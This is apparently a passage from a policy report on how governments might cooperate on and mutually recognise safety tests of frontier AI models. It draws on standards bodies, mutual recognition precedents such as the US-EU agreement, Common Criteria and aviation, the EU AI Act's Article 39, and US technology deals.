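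Britain published a code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025 and submitted it to ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, which issued a technical specification based on it the same year. This took much less time than ISO/IEC 42001 did, partly because the government had already written the text and consulted on it. However, the code sets out good security practice, so its quick adoption does not show that standards bodies could agree on a standard for testing frontier models as quickly.

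Governments also publish comparison tables, often called crosswalks, that match the requirements of one framework with those of another. In 2023 NIST and Singapore published one for the American AI Risk Management Framework and Singapore's AI Verify testing framework. A company that has followed one framework can use the table to see how much of the other it has already covered. Comparisons can also show what is missing, as BSI's 2026 comparison of Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 did. A crosswalk does not change either text or oblige a government to accept certificates issued under the other framework.

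Standards committees can agree on how to describe a test, check an automated judge or report uncertainty, but the institutes would still have to keep their most sensitive test questions out of any published standard.

### Speed, company influence and durability

There is a strong case that standards bodies are too slow for frontier models. Models' scores on UK AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks rose steeply between early 2024 and 2025, in less time than ISO allows for an accelerated project. If SC 42 had started a standard based on those tasks in early 2024, the tasks would probably have been too easy by the time it was published. Europe's record suggests that more urgency would help only a little. Smith points out that revising the EU's cement standard has taken more than a decade, and cement changes much less than AI.

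The objection applies mainly to standards for particular tests. Advice to record a model's settings or read the transcripts of failed tasks goes out of date much more slowly. Informal cooperation hasn't produced written methods very quickly either. The Network published detailed guidance 20 months after its founding, and that guidance is still incomplete. The institutes' real advantage is that they can test a new model within weeks, before anyone has agreed on a common method.

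It is harder to judge how far companies dominate the process. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate European AI standard-setting. The Commission replied that writing technical requirements takes industry expertise, and cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The questionnaire is weak evidence against the complaint, because an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. The complaint had asked for consultants to disclose whom they represent. The Commission also admitted that it has no official statistics and that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs them.

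Some groups outside industry have influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, not just AI. Even with EU funding, such groups struggle with the cost and length of the process, which large companies can bear more easily. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the work more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing the experts' employers and clients would be a good start, because outsiders could then check the complaint.

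Company influence also has a practical benefit, because developers are more likely to follow a method that their own engineers helped to write, and to object early if it would not work. But they may agree only to requirements they already meet. That risk matters more for a rule on when a model is too dangerous to release than for a common way of reporting test results. Governments should not leave such a rule to a committee with many company employees.

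Standards last partly because many people have a stake in them. Companies train staff, auditors sell certificates and customers write the standard into contracts, so abandoning it would hurt all of them. The American member of ISO, ANSI, is also a private body, so a change of government affects it less than it affects CAISI. The Commerce Department could not cancel ISO/IEC 42001 with a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June.

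Unlike the Network, SC 42 includes China. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a testing method that Chinese developers never use would miss an important part of the field. To work together on a standard, the American and Chinese governments need to agree on a text, but they don't need to trust each other or share secrets. The United States is still competing, as Lutnick's instructions to CAISI show. But an American delegation that wants a strict testing standard needs support from two-thirds of the participating members, and it is more likely to get that support if it can persuade countries outside its own alliances.

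## When one country accepts another's tests

Even when two countries use the same standard, a product may have to be tested in both, because neither government has to accept the other's results. A mutual recognition agreement requires them to do so. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, counted more than 130 such agreements worldwide, most often for telecoms equipment, medicines and electronic goods. No such agreement appears to cover safety tests of frontier AI models.

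### How mutual recognition works

In an ordinary agreement of this kind, each country keeps its own rules but accepts the other's testing. The 1998 *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement* between the United States and the European Community sets out a typical procedure.

The governments first list the products and legal requirements that the agreement covers. Each government then names authorities to choose and supervise its testing bodies. These authorities often rely on accreditation, in which an independent organisation checks that a laboratory has competent staff, suitable equipment and no stake in the result.

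When one government proposes a testing body, the other has 60 days to confirm it or object. A government that objects must provide documented evidence that the body is incompetent or breaks the rules. A joint committee, which decides only by unanimous consent, can order a check of the body. Many sectors have a transition period of 18 months to three years, during which regulators study each other's work. The duty to accept results starts only when that period ends successfully.

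Each government must keep auditing its own testers, and the two governments can agree to audit them together. If one government loses confidence in a listed tester, it explains why in writing and the tester can reply. Officials have ten days to settle the matter, and then the joint committee has another ten. If neither settles it, the complaining government can have the tester suspended, though it normally still accepts the tester's earlier results.

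Regulators can still take a dangerous product off the market immediately, as long as they give the other side their reasons within 15 days. Either government can leave the agreement with six months' notice, as under Australia's AI memoranda with Canada and Singapore, but it is legally required to accept the other's test results until it leaves.

Australia and New Zealand go further and accept each other's rules. With some exceptions, a shop in Sydney can sell anything that a shop in Auckland can legally sell, even if Australian requirements differ. Their arrangement is formally non-binding because it includes the Australian states, which cannot sign treaties. It works because both countries passed laws to carry it out.

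### The US-EU agreement: electrical goods and medicines

The 1998 agreement had annexes for six sectors. The annexes on telecoms equipment and electromagnetic compatibility (whether a device interferes with others) came into operation in 2000 and still work. The one on recreational boats lapsed in 2006, and those on medical devices, electrical safety and medicines inspections never came into operation. *Transatlantic MRAs* (Pelkmans and Correia de Brito, 2015) concluded that the agreement had succeeded for only about one-fifth of the trade it was meant to help.

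The electrical safety annex failed because the United States and the EU regulated the same goods differently. In American workplaces, most electrical equipment needs approval from an independent laboratory that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) recognises. In the EU, manufacturers of most such equipment can declare for themselves that it meets the rules. American exporters therefore already had easy access to Europe, while European exporters needed OSHA to recognise European laboratories.

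Fifteen EU member states proposed laboratories, in applications written largely in languages other than English. OSHA rejected several applications because they were incomplete or because of the language, insisted on visiting the laboratories itself, and in October 2000 began to charge for its reviews. The European Commission considered this a breach of the agreement. The Commission had a good case on the visits, since the annex said that OSHA "shall rely on" European authorities to conduct them. Correia de Brito and colleagues think a working joint committee could have solved the language problem.

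OSHA's caution also had a legal basis. American law requires OSHA's safety rules to provide a high degree of worker protection. When the agency later refused a related European request to accept manufacturers' own declarations, it found no good evidence that they would provide this protection (*Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity*, 2010). It also estimated that policing declarations would cost about $360 million a year, compared with $1 million for its laboratory programme. Trade negotiators had promised recognition in 1998, but they could not change OSHA's legal duty. European manufacturers were still asking for an agreement on electrical equipment and machinery in 2023, according to their trade association, Orgalim (2023).

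OSHA allows a more limited form of reliance. A laboratory that it recognises can use test reports from foreign laboratories in an international scheme, but the recognised laboratory must take responsibility for the final approval. This saves some repeat testing without requiring OSHA to trust every foreign certifier.

The medicines annex covers factory inspections, and each side still decides for itself which drugs to approve. The annex failed at first for similar reasons. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to examine each European country's laws and practices, and to train and inspect alongside its officials, before accepting their work, but the two sides never finished this process.

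The EU and US tried again from 2014, two years after Congress explicitly authorised the FDA to recognise foreign inspections. BioPharm International's *EU and US Pledge to Recognize Each Other's GMP Inspections* reports that FDA staff had observed 14 audits of European inspectorates by March 2017. The amended annex took effect that November, when the FDA recognised the inspectorates of eight countries, including Britain. *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), from the EU's medicines agency (EMA), shows that the FDA added the others in stages until July 2019, often several on the same day. The FDA finished assessing the authorities for veterinary medicines in May 2026.

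The two sides now normally do not repeat each other's inspections, though either can still inspect any factory in the other's territory. European importers no longer have to retest American medicines on arrival if the manufacturer has already done the required checks. Since October 2025, EU authorities have also been able to rely, case by case, on FDA inspections in other countries.

The second attempt succeeded mainly because the FDA could judge each inspectorate separately and watch it being audited. A weak authority in one country did not hold up recognition of the rest. Both sides were also doing the same job under similar rules, and recognition freed their inspectors to visit riskier factories elsewhere. Even so, the FDA did not recognise every EU authority for human medicines until more than twenty years after the original agreement.

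Britain and the United States also have a binding agreement of this kind. It has been in force since January 2021 and covers telecoms equipment and electromagnetic compatibility, according to NIST's *US-UK Mutual Recognition Agreement*. The two governments therefore already know how to recognise each other's test bodies, at least in these areas. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also supports the telecoms part of the American agreement with the EU.

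### Chemical safety data

Mutual Acceptance of Data is a system for sharing chemical safety tests among members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. It rests on a binding 1981 OECD decision. Governments "shall" accept data from another member if the laboratory followed OECD test guidelines and the principles of good laboratory practice, according to the text reproduced by Concawe, an oil industry research body. The principles cover tasks ranging from calibrating equipment to storing records. National authorities inspect the laboratories, and non-members can join if they meet the same conditions.

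Governments accept the test data but draw their own conclusions. Japan and France can use the same pesticide study, and one can approve the pesticide while the other bans it. This makes a duty to accept data easier for governments to agree to than a duty to admit the product.

OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* puts the net saving at about €309 million a year. The figure covers the organisation's whole chemical safety programme, including software that predicts a chemical's effects without a new experiment. Most of the saving comes from pesticides. Companies introduced an average of 11 new ones in each region, at a testing cost of €21.5 million each, or €236.5 million in total. They sold them in an average of 3.5 regions. The OECD assumed that, without shared methods, each additional region would have rejected 35% of the data:

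2.5 additional regions × 35% × €236.5 million ≈ €207 million

The result depends heavily on the assumed 35% rejection rate, which comes from surveys of the chemical industry. At 20%, the saving on pesticides would fall to about €118 million. The OECD considers 35% cautious, because regulators might reject far more data from unfamiliar methods. At either rate, the saving is large compared with the programme's annual cost of €8.4 million.

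### Aircraft after the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely on one another's work for much more complicated products. The authority in the manufacturer's home country examines a new aircraft design in full. Under bilateral safety agreements, foreign authorities accept much of that work and focus on new or unusual features. The agreement between the United States and the EU is binding and has been in force since 2011.

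Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty data from a single sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. An international panel of regulators later found that the FAA had not fully understood the software.

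China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019 and the EU did so the next day, both before the United States. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency then carried out its own review and test flights instead of relying on the FAA's approval of the repairs. It let the aircraft return to service in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA, and has since examined other new Boeing designs more closely.

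The agreement survived because it let European regulators do more of their own checking when they lost trust in the FAA. AI institutes would need the same freedom. They would also need to know how much of a partner's evaluation the developer's own staff had done, because foreign regulators had not fully understood how much of the FAA's work Boeing was doing.

### Common Criteria, the closest parallel

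More than thirty governments take part in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which covers the security of IT products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. Like the AI memoranda, it is non-binding. The participants acknowledge that it has no legal force, nationally or internationally, and agree not to take one another to court over it.

A company that wants a certificate pays a licensed laboratory to evaluate its product against published security requirements. A government certification body supervises the laboratory, reviews its report and issues the certificate. Experts from other participating countries periodically check each certification body, partly by following an evaluation as it happens.

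Some participants issue certificates, while others only accept them. Cyprus joined as an accepting country in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still accepts them. An AI arrangement could use the same division, so a country without a large testing institute could benefit from other countries' test results.

The governments also limit which certificates they accept from one another. Evaluations have seven assurance levels, and at the higher levels testers examine the design and code more thoroughly and attempt more difficult attacks. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, explains that the 2014 arrangement covers certificates up to level 2, as well as those based on detailed requirements that participants have developed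 together for a type of product. The participants lowered the limit from level 4 because they wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce, which is harder when an evaluation depends on the skill of individual testers. Some European governments, which work together more closely, have recognised higher levels among themselves.

The certificates matter because of national purchasing rules. The US government, for instance, requires certification for many commercial security products in its national security systems. A company with a recognised certificate can therefore sell to several governments without paying for a new evaluation in each country, even though the arrangement is not binding.

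Certification does not guarantee that a product is secure. In 2017 researchers found that widely used Infineon chips generated weak encryption keys, although the chips had passed Common Criteria evaluations at high levels. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. A certificate also applies to a particular version of a product, so an update can introduce flaws after the laboratory has finished testing. AI developers often change their models and safeguards, which would make this problem worse.

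| System | Legal form | What governments accept | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–EU mutual recognition agreement | Binding | Certificates and inspections in listed sectors | Works for telecoms, electromagnetic compatibility and, since 2017, medicines; failed for electrical safety |
| OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data | Binding | Chemical test data, but not conclusions about safety | Large savings, though the estimate depends on industry surveys |
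| US–EU aviation safety agreement | Binding | Much of the home authority's certification work | Survived the 737 MAX crashes, with closer European checks |
| Common Criteria | Non-binding | IT security certificates, mostly at lower assurance levels | In use since 1998; reduced its scope in 2014 |

### What AI testing lacks

AI testing has no stable requirements. A chemical laboratory can use the same test guideline for years, whereas a set of hacking challenges can become too easy for new models within months. Governments have also not publicly agreed on how many challenges a model must complete to count as dangerous. Without such a threshold, two institutes can exchange scores but cannot issue a certificate that means the same thing in both countries.

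There is also no established system for accrediting the testers of frontier models. Accreditation bodies assess laboratories in many fields against ISO/IEC 17025, a general international standard, but they need a settled method to check the work against. UK AISI and CAISI have skilled staff, yet no outside body certifies that either can reliably detect a dangerous capability. The Network's joint exercises let members learn from one another but do not end with a decision on whether a member is competent.

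Results are hard to repeat as well. In the Network's first exercise, three institutes gave one model the same reading test and got scores almost ten points apart. An institute also cannot check a partner's result if the tasks are classified or the developer has withdrawn access to that version of the model. Medicines inspectors handle trade secrets, but their agreement lets them exchange full reports in confidence.

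The most important gap is that governments usually make no legal decision in which a foreign test result could count. When the EU accepts an FDA inspection, it can skip one that its own law would otherwise require. Neither Britain nor the United States requires a frontier model to pass a government test before release, so a developer gains no legal permission when one country accepts the other's evaluation. If both countries required a test, developers would have a strong reason to lobby for mutual recognition, as exporters of radios and medicines did. But a government that made release depend on today's tests would be relying on results that another competent institute might not reproduce.

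### When do two results differ?

In a hypothetical example, two institutes test the same model. Each draws 100 tasks at random from a large pool and gives the model one attempt at each. The model completes 40 tasks at institute A and 52 at institute B. It looks as if institute B tested a more capable model or was better at getting it to perform.

The gap is 12 percentage points, but some of it could be luck, since one institute may have drawn easier tasks. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary if the institutes repeated the exercise:

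√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 100) ≈ 0.07, or 7 points

The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 12 ± 13.7 points (about 1.96 standard errors on either side), or roughly −2 to +26. Because the interval includes zero, the institutes cannot rule out that the model did equally well in both tests. But the data also fit a difference of 20 points or more, so the institutes cannot conclude that the results agree.

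With 400 tasks at each institute and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about +5 to +19 points, and chance alone would be an unlikely explanation for the difference. Giving the model the same 100 tasks at both institutes could also narrow the interval. If it completed the same 40 tasks in both tests and 12 more at institute B, the interval would be about +6 to +18 points, but if it succeeded on very different tasks in each test, the interval would remain almost as wide as before.

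This uncertainty matters most near a threshold. Suppose both countries restricted any model that completed at least 50 of the 100 tasks. The model could be released under institute A's result but not under institute B's, even though the difference between the two results may fall within the uncertainty. A developer would prefer institute A's certificate. Governments that wanted to recognise each other's results would therefore need a rule for borderline scores, such as requiring a larger test or a joint one.

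Even a gap too large to be due to chance may have nothing to do with the model's abilities, so the institutes would need to check several other possible causes.

| Possible cause | What the institutes could compare |
|---|---|
| Different versions of the model, or different safeguards | The exact version and settings from the developer |
| Different instructions, tools or agent software | The code and prompts |
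| More attempts, time or computing power in one test | The limits for each task |
| Harder tasks in one set | Scores of an older model on both sets |
| Tasks or solutions in the model's training data | Scores on new, private tasks |
| Different scoring rules or automated judges | Both institutes' scores for the same answers |
| Faults in the test computers | Records of failed attempts |

Similar scores can be misleading for the same reasons. For example, a generous scoring rule at one institute could offset its weaker tools, so that its result matches another institute's by accident.

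### Article 39 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act already allows for foreign assessors. Some high-risk AI systems need approval from a "notified body", an independent organisation that an EU member state has authorised to assess them. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 39* page, a body from a non-EU country can do this work if that country has an agreement with the EU. The foreign body must meet the same requirements as a European one or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance".

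Article 39 does not by itself authorise any assessor. One of the Act's recitals, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, supports mutual recognition wherever a competent assessor is based, in line with WTO rules. It also encourages the Commission to negotiate agreements for this purpose. The EU and the United States could add an annex on AI to their 1998 agreement by exchanging letters, but American regulators would have to be willing to carry it out. Britain has no general agreement with the EU on accepting product tests, so a British assessor would have to wait for one. Canada and the EU have so far planned only exploratory talks.

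Even with an agreement, foreign assessors would have a limited role. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers of high-risk systems for education, employment and law enforcement assess their own compliance, without a notified body. Providers of biometric systems can generally do the same if they fully apply harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, they need a notified body. Outside assessment is also required for AI in products that already need it under other EU laws, such as some medical devices.

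Where the AI Act's own procedure requires a notified body, that body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documents. This is closer to an ISO/IEC 42001 audit than to UK AISI's attempts to make a model carry out a cyberattack. Article 39 also does not cover the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which the EU AI Office enforces without notified bodies. The office could use a British evaluation of a frontier model, but Article 39 would not require it to accept the results.

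## Broad technology deals and the place of AI testing in them

In September 2025 Britain and the United States included cooperation between their AI institutes in a technology deal that also covered nuclear reactors, quantum computers and telecoms. Three months later the United States suspended the whole deal in a dispute about food standards, online safety law and a tax on digital services. The dispute was not about testing AI models, but the suspension also put the testing clause on hold.

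### The UK-US Technology Prosperity Deal

President Trump and Keir Starmer signed the deal on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the British prime minister's country house. The *Memorandum of Understanding*, published by the White House, lists eight areas of work on AI. Most concern research, exports, infrastructure and skills. The eighth is the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI. The two institutes are to work toward best practices in measurement science and standards for AI models, better understand what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff.

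The governments promised more on testing in their 2024 memorandum, which included at least one joint test and a broad exchange of information. The new clause has neither, though its wording on staff exchanges is slightly firmer. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) states that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. "Refocuses" is more accurate than "strengthens", because the shared mission is now to promote "secure AI innovation".

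Other parts of the deal are much more exact, with targets an outsider can check. The governments want regulators to review reactor designs within two years and license sites within one, and they aim to stop using Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028. The clause on the AI institutes has no date or number, so a few meetings and one secondment could satisfy it.

The deal creates no legal obligations and commits no money. Either government can leave by giving written notice, which takes effect after 180 days unless the two agree on another date. The governments also planned for a working group of ministers to meet within six months and for formal talks every year to review progress. Both deadlines run from the day the deal "becomes operative", which depends on trade.

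### The trade condition and the suspension

Under Section III, the deal becomes operative alongside "substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the Economic Prosperity Deal, the trade agreement the two countries reached in May 2025. According to *The US UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, an analysis by the business lobby BritishAmerican Business, the trade agreement set a basic American tariff of 10% on most British goods, eased tariffs on cars and aircraft parts, and opened the British market further to American farm products.

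Much of that agreement was unfinished. In May the White House listed digital trade, intellectual property, labour, the environment and product standards as subjects still to settle. It also complained that Britain had kept its Digital Services Tax, and wanted the tax removed "promptly". The technology deal does not define "substantive progress" or specify who judges it, so the United States could cite any of these subjects as a reason to wait.

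The United States suspended its technology deal with Britain in December 2025. Michael West Media's *US suspends technology deal with Britain* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that British officials confirmed the suspension on 15 December and said it had happened the week before. The Americans wanted concessions on rules for food and industrial goods. Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025), citing the New York Times, adds that they also objected to Britain's online safety rules and digital tax. A statement quoted in Xinhua's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) invoked Section III, so the United States could treat the trade condition as unmet and stop work at once, without giving notice or waiting 180 days.

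British ministers insisted they would not negotiate away digital regulation or the tax. The next day the government said it wanted talks to resume promptly, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025).

The deal had only partly recovered by late October 2026. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that talks restarted in February but remained stuck on the tax and online safety. The tax takes 2% of what large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users, so it falls mostly on American companies. Trump has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes. In August Andy Burnham's government said it was willing to discuss the tax, though reportedly only to replace it with an international solution. Companies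 had announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, but Kirkwood notes that some of those pledges have since been abandoned.

Some of the planned cooperation went ahead separately. The two governments were due to sign agreements on fusion energy in September 2026, including the use of AI and computing in fusion research, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026). Fusion was also part of the 2025 deal, so the governments could evidently work on it without first settling the digital tax.

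### Testing during the suspension

The suspension seems to have had little effect on the AI institutes. The Network met in San Diego the same month, and six months later both governments tested Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch. It is harder to tell whether the suspension delayed staff exchanges.

The institutes could carry on because they did not need the new deal. UK AISI gets its access to models from the companies, and the 2024 memorandum already allowed officials on both sides to work together. The governments also wrote in the Technology Prosperity Deal that it was not meant to affect their existing agreements. The word "agreements" might not cover a non-binding memorandum, but the two are separate political texts, so suspending the deal did not cancel the memorandum.

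The deal also did not help Britain when it lost access to models in 2026. The clause on the institutes contains no promise of access. The planned ministerial working group might have been a natural place to raise the problem, but the deal had stalled.

### The deals with Japan and South Korea

The United States signed similar deals with Japan on 28 October 2025 and with South Korea the next day, during Trump's visit to Asia. Both are non-binding and cover AI, quantum technology, telecoms, biotechnology, space and research security. Each includes cooperation between CAISI and the partner's AI safety institute, in terms close to those agreed with Britain. The clause is a useful addition for Japan's institute, which does not appear to have its own memorandum with a foreign counterpart.

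Both countries were also negotiating over tariffs. Japan had promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, and South Korea $350 billion, in return for a 15% tariff on most of their goods. In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise South Korea's rate to 25% because its parliament had not yet approved the investment plan. A government can link two subjects without a clause like Section III, so an American official who wanted to put pressure on Seoul could also have held up the technology deal.

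In July 2026, South Korea's institute signed a memorandum with its Canadian counterpart. This is a more protected form of cooperation because the agreement is between the two institutes and has no announced link to trade or investment.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group of governments that want to depend less on unfriendly countries for the minerals, chips, energy and equipment needed for AI. It began in December 2025, when the United States and six allies adopted the *Pax Silica Declaration* in Washington. Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains* lists the allies as Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing. The governments recognised that "trustworthy systems are essential" to their security and prosperity, but the declaration is mainly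 about supply chains.

Press reports give very different numbers of members, partly because the group has produced several texts with different signatories.

| Text | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | Seven at first; the group had grown to 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan after the June 2026 summit |
| Declaration on AI Opportunity | June 2026 | 35 economies |
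| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | Ten countries |

The figures for June come from Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, which calls the second text a joint statement. The ten signatories in November were the original seven plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which relays the State Department's press release, and Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) give the same list. The Netherlands, which joined the group in June, is not on it.

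In the San Francisco Declaration, the governments agree to protect sensitive technology that could give a hostile country a military or economic advantage if it were stolen or illegally transferred. They also agree to protect infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. They call for stronger enforcement of each country's own protective rules, which brings the group close to export control without a common control list.

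The governments proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, industrial adoption of AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. Their official names use "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. The security and resilience group could take up model testing, since a company that buys a foreign AI system may want to know whether it has hidden weaknesses. But Times of Oman describes the group's purpose as protecting technology and supply chains, and mentions no role for the AI institutes.

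Testing would not fit easily into Pax Silica. Only six of the Network's ten members signed the November declaration. Canada, which has an active testing institute and agreements with several of the others, does not belong to Pax Silica, and Bean lists its exclusion among the criticisms of the group. The organisers also have a different aim. A test that finds a dangerous capability is often an argument for some restriction, but Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads the initiative, said at the June summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026).

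Membership may also limit a country's other partnerships. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a draft American letter from August warning the 35 signatories that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. If the United States adopted that position, a government might hesitate to let its institute compare methods with Chinese scientists, even on subjects such as preventing model theft or the misuse of biology.

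More money has been proposed for Pax Silica than for any of the testing memoranda, although little of it is certain. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to allocate $250 million for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. In August it invited bids for a project worth up to $50 million to build a system for checking cargo, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent. The public listing for the cargo project gave its estimated total funding as $0.

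### A binding agreement with China that leaves AI out

The United States has a legally binding agreement on scientific cooperation with China, its main rival in AI. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it on 31 January 1979, weeks after the two countries established diplomatic relations. It sets general terms, such as how partners handle intellectual property, and government agencies arrange specific projects under it. Neither country has to carry out or pay for any given project. On Abbott and colleagues' scale, the agreement is high in obligation and low in precision.

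The agreement has still produced important research. In the 1990s Chinese and American scientists followed almost 250,000 women in China and found that folic acid pills taken around the start of pregnancy greatly reduced spina bifida and related birth defects. Many countries now require or recommend adding folic acid to flour, partly because of that study.

The agreement is binding, but it is still exposed to politics because it has to be renewed about every five years. When it came up for renewal in 2023, Republicans on the House committee on China wanted to end it, arguing that American research was helping the Chinese military. The Biden administration extended it twice, by six months each time, then let it lapse in August 2024. On 13 December, the two governments signed a protocol renewing it for five years from that August.

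The renewed agreement is much narrower. It covers only basic research between government agencies and adds rules on keeping researchers safe, giving both sides equal access to data and settling disputes. The State Department stressed that the agreement does not support work on critical and emerging technologies, which the American government considers to include AI. Research on how to measure a model's abilities might count as basic science, but an American agency would have trouble using the agreement to justify a joint test of a frontier model.

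### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The United States and China share a few general commitments on AI, but none provides for testing. On 1 November 2023 both signed the Bletchley Park summit declaration, in which 28 countries and the EU recognised the risks of frontier models. The next day a smaller group of governments, including the United States but not China, endorsed a plan for testing models before and after release.

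Later that month Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI risks. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a clear commitment on a very serious risk, but it has no provision for verifying compliance, and a government is very unlikely to let a rival inspect its nuclear command systems.

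Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, which cover United Nations reform, oil products, international courts and nuclear weapons. The leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but did not mention AI or repeat the 2024 commitment on human control. The omission does not rule out separate talks between Washington and Beijing.

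American testers can examine many Chinese models without an agreement, because the strongest ones are open-weight. CAISI did this with several DeepSeek models in September 2025 and published a critical report on their security. Chinese testers have no such access to the closed American models, so China would gain more from a joint testing agreement than the United States would. That makes an early agreement unlikely, although the two countries could still exchange testing methods or warn each other of a serious incident without sharing models.

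### Wide deal or narrow memorandum

| Arrangement | Legal effect | Place of AI testing | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK–US AI memorandum (2024) | Non-binding, judging by the summary | Main subject | Loss of access to models; a change of policy |
| UK–US Technology Prosperity Deal | Non-binding | Part of one clause | Any serious trade dispute |
| US deals with Japan and South Korea | Non-binding | Part of one clause | Disputes over tariffs or investment |
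| Pax Silica | Non-binding | None announced | Lack of money; disagreement about China |
| US–China science agreement | Binding | None | Failure to renew it |

A broad technology deal brings AI testing to the attention of people who would otherwise ignore it. Few presidents or prime ministers will read a memorandum between two scientific institutes, but their offices prepare for signing ceremonies and want results to announce. An institute's director can then cite the deal when asking for staff or money. This has not visibly worked for CAISI, which still has little money.

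Bargaining power is probably a better reason for Britain to want a wide deal. Britain has little to offer in a negotiation about testing alone, but in a wider one it could in principle trade a concession on farm imports, digital taxes or defence for a firm promise of access to models. The 2025 deal contains no such exchange, though Britain could ask for one if it ever gives up its digital tax.

The suspension showed that tying AI testing to a broader deal can also put it at risk. American negotiators who want Britain to accept US food standards have no reason to keep the AI clause out of the dispute unless someone in their own government defends it. CAISI was badly placed to do so because its leadership changed repeatedly in 2026.

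Combining testing with trade promotion can also create a conflict of interest. In the Technology Prosperity Deal, the two governments promise to promote exports of each other's chips, data centres and models. If UK AISI found a serious flaw in an American model that both governments were helping to sell, publishing the finding could embarrass them. There is no public evidence that this has influenced a test. The pressure not to publish would be weaker under a memorandum that covered only science and security.

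A narrow memorandum gives trade negotiators less to threaten, but cooperation under it can fade without anyone outside the institutes noticing. It also does not protect access from an intervention aimed at testing itself, such as the White House's request of September 2026.

Governments can use both a memorandum between their institutes and a wide deal, as Britain and the United States did, apparently without planning to. The memorandum could set the working rules on contacts, confidentiality and test methods, and the wide deal could provide for money and regular meetings of ministers. To avoid a repeat of December 2025, the wide deal would also need to state that the institutes' work continues if either government suspends the rest.

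## Why governments keep or break promises that are not law

No government has a legal duty to follow the Basel accords on bank capital, yet more than a hundred countries have written them into their banking rules. A government may keep a non-binding promise because breaking it would provoke retaliation, damage its reputation or bring it no benefit, or because national law has since made the promise compulsory. Almost no national law does this for promises on AI testing, and the other reasons are weaker there than in banking.

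### Four explanations

Governments keep treaties for the same reasons they keep non-binding promises, because states can rarely take one another to court. Bradley and colleagues conclude that non-binding agreements often work much like binding ones.

Under reciprocity, a government keeps its promise because its partner would otherwise stop too. Suppose that an institute gains a benefit *b* each month from its partner's findings and bears a cost *c* for sharing its own, and that *p* is the chance that the arrangement lasts another month. If the institute stops sharing, it enjoys its partner's findings for one more month and then gets nothing. Sharing is worth (*b* − *c*) / (1 − *p*) over time, while cheating is worth *b*, so sharing pays if

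*p* ≥ *c* / *b*

With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 4, the chance of another month has to be at least 40%. If the partner can offer only half as much, the chance has to be at least 80%.

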